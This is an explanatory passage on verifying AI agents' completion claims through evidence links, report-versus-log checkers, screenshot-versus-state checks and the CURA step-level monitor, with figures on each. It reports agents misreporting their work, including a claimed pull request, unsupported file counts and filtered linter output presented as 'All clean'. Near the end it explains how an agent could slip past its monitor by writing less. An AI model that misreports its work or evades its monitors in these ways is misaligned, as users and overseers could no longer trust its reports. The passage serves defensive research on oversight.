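A partial test is more realistic for a booking. The request gives a day and a price limit, and a program could compare both with the hotel's confirmation email. This would catch a booking for the wrong Friday without any judgement about what "near" means, provided the agent can't edit or forge the email.

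### Links from claims to evidence

When nobody can test the end state, software can still look for evidence in the log for each claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that an outcome claim, such as "The room is confirmed", needs a link to the action that verified it, such as opening the reservation afterwards. They suggest marking every outcome claim that has no such action in the log.

A program that compares an agent's report with its log would catch some of the false claims found by hand. One coding agent said it had created a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project, but its log contained only commands for inspecting a test run and reading files. Other agents gave totals, such as 39 modified files, that nothing in their logs could confirm. The program could flag such claims without deciding whether they were true.

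Two systems that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite create the links in different ways. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside an unmodified coding agent and copies its messages, commands and outputs. A second model then groups these records into steps and connects them. A "supports" link connects evidence to a claim, and a "checked by" link connects a change to the test that examined it. In *TRACER* (2026), the working agent creates the links itself. As it writes each sentence, it names the tool call and the evidence that the sentence relies on, and says how the evidence supports the sentence.

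In one LEDGER session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library handled missing points in a network, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but links in the session's records showed which test covered which behaviour, so a user who asked "What exactly did you test?" could get an answer there.

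Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions and did not measure how often its links were right. A fixed program copies the underlying records, but a model interprets them, and Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". Results from HANSEL, which picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer, give some idea of the error rate. On the runs that Zhang and colleagues had marked by hand, about 80% of the pages HANSEL chose were relevant, and it found 86% of the relevant pages. It occasionally presented the model's own reasoning as text from a page, which would make an unsupported claim look well supported.

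TRACER has a different weakness. The agent chooses its own evidence, so it can cite a real step that proves little. A program can easily confirm that the step took place, but deciding whether it supports the sentence that cites it takes judgement.

The agent can also distort the evidence before anyone links to it. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent ran a tool that looks for errors but kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", and a link from that claim to the command would have looked convincing, but a later check found a formatting error.

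Knowing that evidence is missing may be more useful to a listener than getting links to evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its own knowledge, without opening a page to check. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, and a phone could simply read out, "The agent didn't look this up." HANSEL usually displays highlighted pages, which would be no use to someone who can't see them.

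### A model that compares the report with the log

Links tell a reader where to look, but someone still has to judge the evidence. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built using GPT-6 Astra, finds the relevant evidence and judges it. It compares the checkable claims in a coding agent's complete report with the records from before the report, then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. Its search is guided by the same study's categories of false claim, such as claims that rely on evidence from an older version of the program.

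Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector, unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% |
| FaithDetector, faithful claims | 96.67% | 97.76% | 97.21% |
| Baseline, unfaithful claims | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% |
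| Baseline, faithful claims | 90.20% | 95.83% | 92.93% |

The headline result is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of claim:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{88.91 + 97.21}{2} = 93.06\%$$

The baseline's macro-F1 is 80.42%, almost 13 points lower. Macro-F1 gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight, although about four in five claims were faithful. A checker that approved every claim would therefore be correct on roughly 80% of them but have a macro-F1 of only about 44%.

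A listener might care more about the share of unfaithful claims that each method missed, which was 13% for FaithDetector and 40% for the baseline. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not.

About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false. If only 2% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, the same error rates would make more than half of the alarms false.

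The test left out claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute, and such claims would be common in a hotel booking. All the reports came from coding agents that worked on public projects. FaithDetector also doesn't look for omissions, such as insurance that the agent never mentions.

### When the evidence is a screenshot

FaithDetector can read a coding agent's commands and their results as text. A model checking a computer-use agent often has to use a screenshot to work out what a click did, and it can misread the screenshot just as the agent can.

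Sometimes the picture doesn't contain the answer. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) states this as a mathematical limit. Let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $S$ be the screen that the checker sees. If a failed run can also end on that screen, a checker that ever accepts runs on the strength of $S$ will accept some failures. To avoid this without rejecting every such run, it needs a reading $R$ from another source that satisfies

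$$I(Y; R \mid S) > 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero if $R$ adds nothing to what the screen shows about success. If a document looks the same on screen whether or not the agent saved it, reading the file will help, but a closer look at the screen won't. The condition is only a minimum, because a source that adds little information will still leave some errors.

Sun and colleagues compared checkers with different access to the machine on Android tasks, on OSWorld and on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software. The table gives the share of failed runs that each checker passed:

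| Checker | Android | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that sees the final screenshot | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| A script written by a model | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA first explores the machine and writes a list of requirements based on the user's request. It then looks for evidence in screenshots, files and databases. It confirms a requirement only if it finds lasting evidence, such as a saved file, and rejects one only if two separate findings contradict it. It gave no verdict in 18% to 30% of runs.

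Across the three sets of tasks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of completion. The Qwen agent made 331 success claims on OSWorld, of which 64 were false. If VeriCUA rejected the same share of those, about 13 would get through. At its OSWorld rate for confirming real successes, it would also confirm about 190 of the 267 true claims. Failures would then make up about 6% of the confirmed claims, compared with 19% of all the agent's claims, but about 77 finished tasks would remain unconfirmed.

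On the Android tasks, a version of VeriCUA that could only look at the screen reached a verdict in 45% of runs. With access to files and databases, VeriCUA reached a verdict in 82% of runs and did not mistake any more failures for successes.

Text from the page can also help a checker that has only a recording. On recorded web tasks, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 33% of runs from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had the accessibility tree, the text listing of a page that screen readers use. Accuracy was 80% in both cases. With only the tree, it reached a verdict on 85% of runs, but accuracy fell to 77%. Much of the evidence was therefore text that a screen reader could in principle read to a blind user.

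VeriCUA's advantage may partly reflect the underlying model, since all the checkers compared above ran on Gemini 3 Flash. On 1,019 recordings labeled by humans, VeriCUA agreed with the labels 87.2% of the time, while a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 agreed 89.7% of the time. On the 284 hardest recordings, each agreed about 70% of the time. The labels for the live tests are also imperfect. VeriCUA passed 28 OSWorld runs that the benchmark's script had marked as failures, but about 18 of them had succeeded.

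On long runs, the decisive evidence may appear well before the end. In one recording, an agent recommended a park as the closest, and two of three judges accepted the answer, although a map 18 steps earlier had shown a closer park. *AgentHorizon*, whose example run has 195 steps, therefore distinguishes judges that receive the whole run at once from judges that search it with tools.

Claims about how the agent worked are harder to check than claims about the result. In every setting that Rosset and colleagues tested, their verifier's ratings matched human judgments less closely on the quality of the process than on the outcome. Such a verifier would be more reliable for checking a claim like "I booked the room" than one like "I compared the hotels carefully".

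VeriCUA took about 97 seconds to check an Android run. That is acceptable for someone waiting in a taxi, but too slow to repeat after every click. Checking every step would also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly objects with probability $\epsilon$, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^T$$

If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, checking every step of a 40-step task would set off at least one in 55% of faultless runs. *Screenshots Are Not State* instead proposes checking only the steps that commit the user to something. For a booking with two such steps, at most 4% of faultless runs would set off a false alarm.

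### An alarm on behaviour

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, does run at every step, but it adds up the evidence before it raises an alarm. It doesn't judge whether the work is right. It compares the run with runs that succeeded, using six signals:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working";
- whether the step is unusual in its duration, its effect on the screen, or the amount the agent wrote;
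- how far the next screen differs from what a simple model, fitted to successful runs, predicts;
- how many tokens the agent produced;
- how the agent's visits are spread across different screens;
- how new the current screen is, since a run that stops reaching new screens is more likely to be stuck.

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them to get a risk score $S_t$ for step $t$. It then updates a running sum, which starts at zero:

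$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

With an alarm at 3, four steps might go like this:

| Step | Risk score $S$ | Calculation | Running sum $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 3.0, alarm |

No single step here would have set off the alarm. Subtracting 0.5 lets the sum fall again after a brief difficulty. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long calm stretch doesn't offset later trouble. The alarm level of 3 is only for illustration, but the main version of CURA uses 16.97.

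Kumar and colleagues chose that level with a statistical test on successful runs that they had set aside. The test supports what they call a certificate, a guarantee with at least 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs will set off the alarm. The certificate covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. It also applies only to runs like those in the test. When a stronger model did the planning, the rate of false alarms tripled.

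At this level, the alarm caught 42.3% of the 71 failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. That is 30 failures and 19 successes, so 61% of runs with an alarm failed, compared with 13% of those without one. By contrast, the agent's own claim of success had barely changed the odds. In repeated tests of CURA on held-out runs, the alarm caught slightly fewer failures (41%).

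If an alarm goes off early enough, another model can intervene. Kumar and colleagues repeated 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive alarm that called in Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 looked at the plan, the recent steps and the screen, then gave the agent a correction or made it plan again. The alarm went off in 38 of the repeats, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. The same number succeeded when Opus 5 planned every task. Some of these successes may be luck, because agents can act differently on each attempt, and the study didn't test interventions at random moments.

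The more sensitive alarm had also gone off in 46 of the 290 successful runs. When the researchers repeated those tasks with Opus 5 on call, eight failed, which reduced the net gain to 15 tasks.

CURA is weakest at catching failures in which the agent finishes quickly and shows little sign of trouble. It caught 17 of the 28 failures in tasks that involved several applications, where agents tend to struggle visibly. It caught only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the media player and word processor. The samples are small, but the results are discouraging for a hotel booking, because an agent that confidently picks the wrong Friday behaves much like one that picks the right one.

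Much of the signal comes from how much the agent wrote. Kumar and colleagues measured how often a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. After the run, CURA's signals achieved 82.8% and the token count alone 80.2%, a difference that could be chance. During the run, CURA usually did better than an alarm based on tokens. With false alarms limited to 10%, CURA caught 41% of failures and the token alarm caught 34%. With a limit of 20%, they caught 56% and 38%, but at 5% the token alarm was slightly ahead. The combination of signals didn't transfer to UI-TARS, where it predicted failure less well than length alone.

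### Is the checker just a second reporter?

A traveller who can't see the booking page can't see the checker's evidence either, so they have to take its confirmation on trust. That confirmation may add little if the checker relied on the same page as the agent. Suppose 100 bookings fail and two checks each miss 20% of the failures. About four will get past both checks if their mistakes are unrelated, but both could miss the same 20 if they rely on the same misleading confirmation page.

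To avoid repeating the agent's mistakes, a checker may need different evidence more than a different model. In Sun and colleagues' live tests, VeriCUA ran on the same model as the agents but could look in places they had not, and it rejected about 80% of the false claims. Adding a check of the screen also improved the results more than repeating the checks of stored data.

The checker also needs a standard that doesn't come from the agent's report. If it takes "Friday the 12th" from the report and the traveller meant the 19th, it will confirm the wrong booking. VeriCUA avoids this by working from the user's request. But if the request leaves something open, such as which of several equally cheap rooms to take, the checker has nothing to test the agent's choice against.

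An agent might learn to influence its checker. It could avoid triggering CURA by writing less and avoiding phrases that suggest difficulty. Kumar and colleagues tested CURA only on agents that had no reason to do this, and they recommend never training an agent against its own monitor. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about FaithDetector. An end-state test is harder to influence if the agent can change the record the test reads only by doing what the test requires.

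The traveller will always have to trust the checker's makers to some extent. But the makers can measure the checker's errors in advance on runs whose outcomes they know, which the traveller can't do with tonight's booking. Those measurements help only if the checker's verdict reaches the traveller unaltered. If the agent passes it on in its closing message, the traveller is relying on the agent's word again, so the verdict should arrive separately, for example as a notification that the agent can't write.
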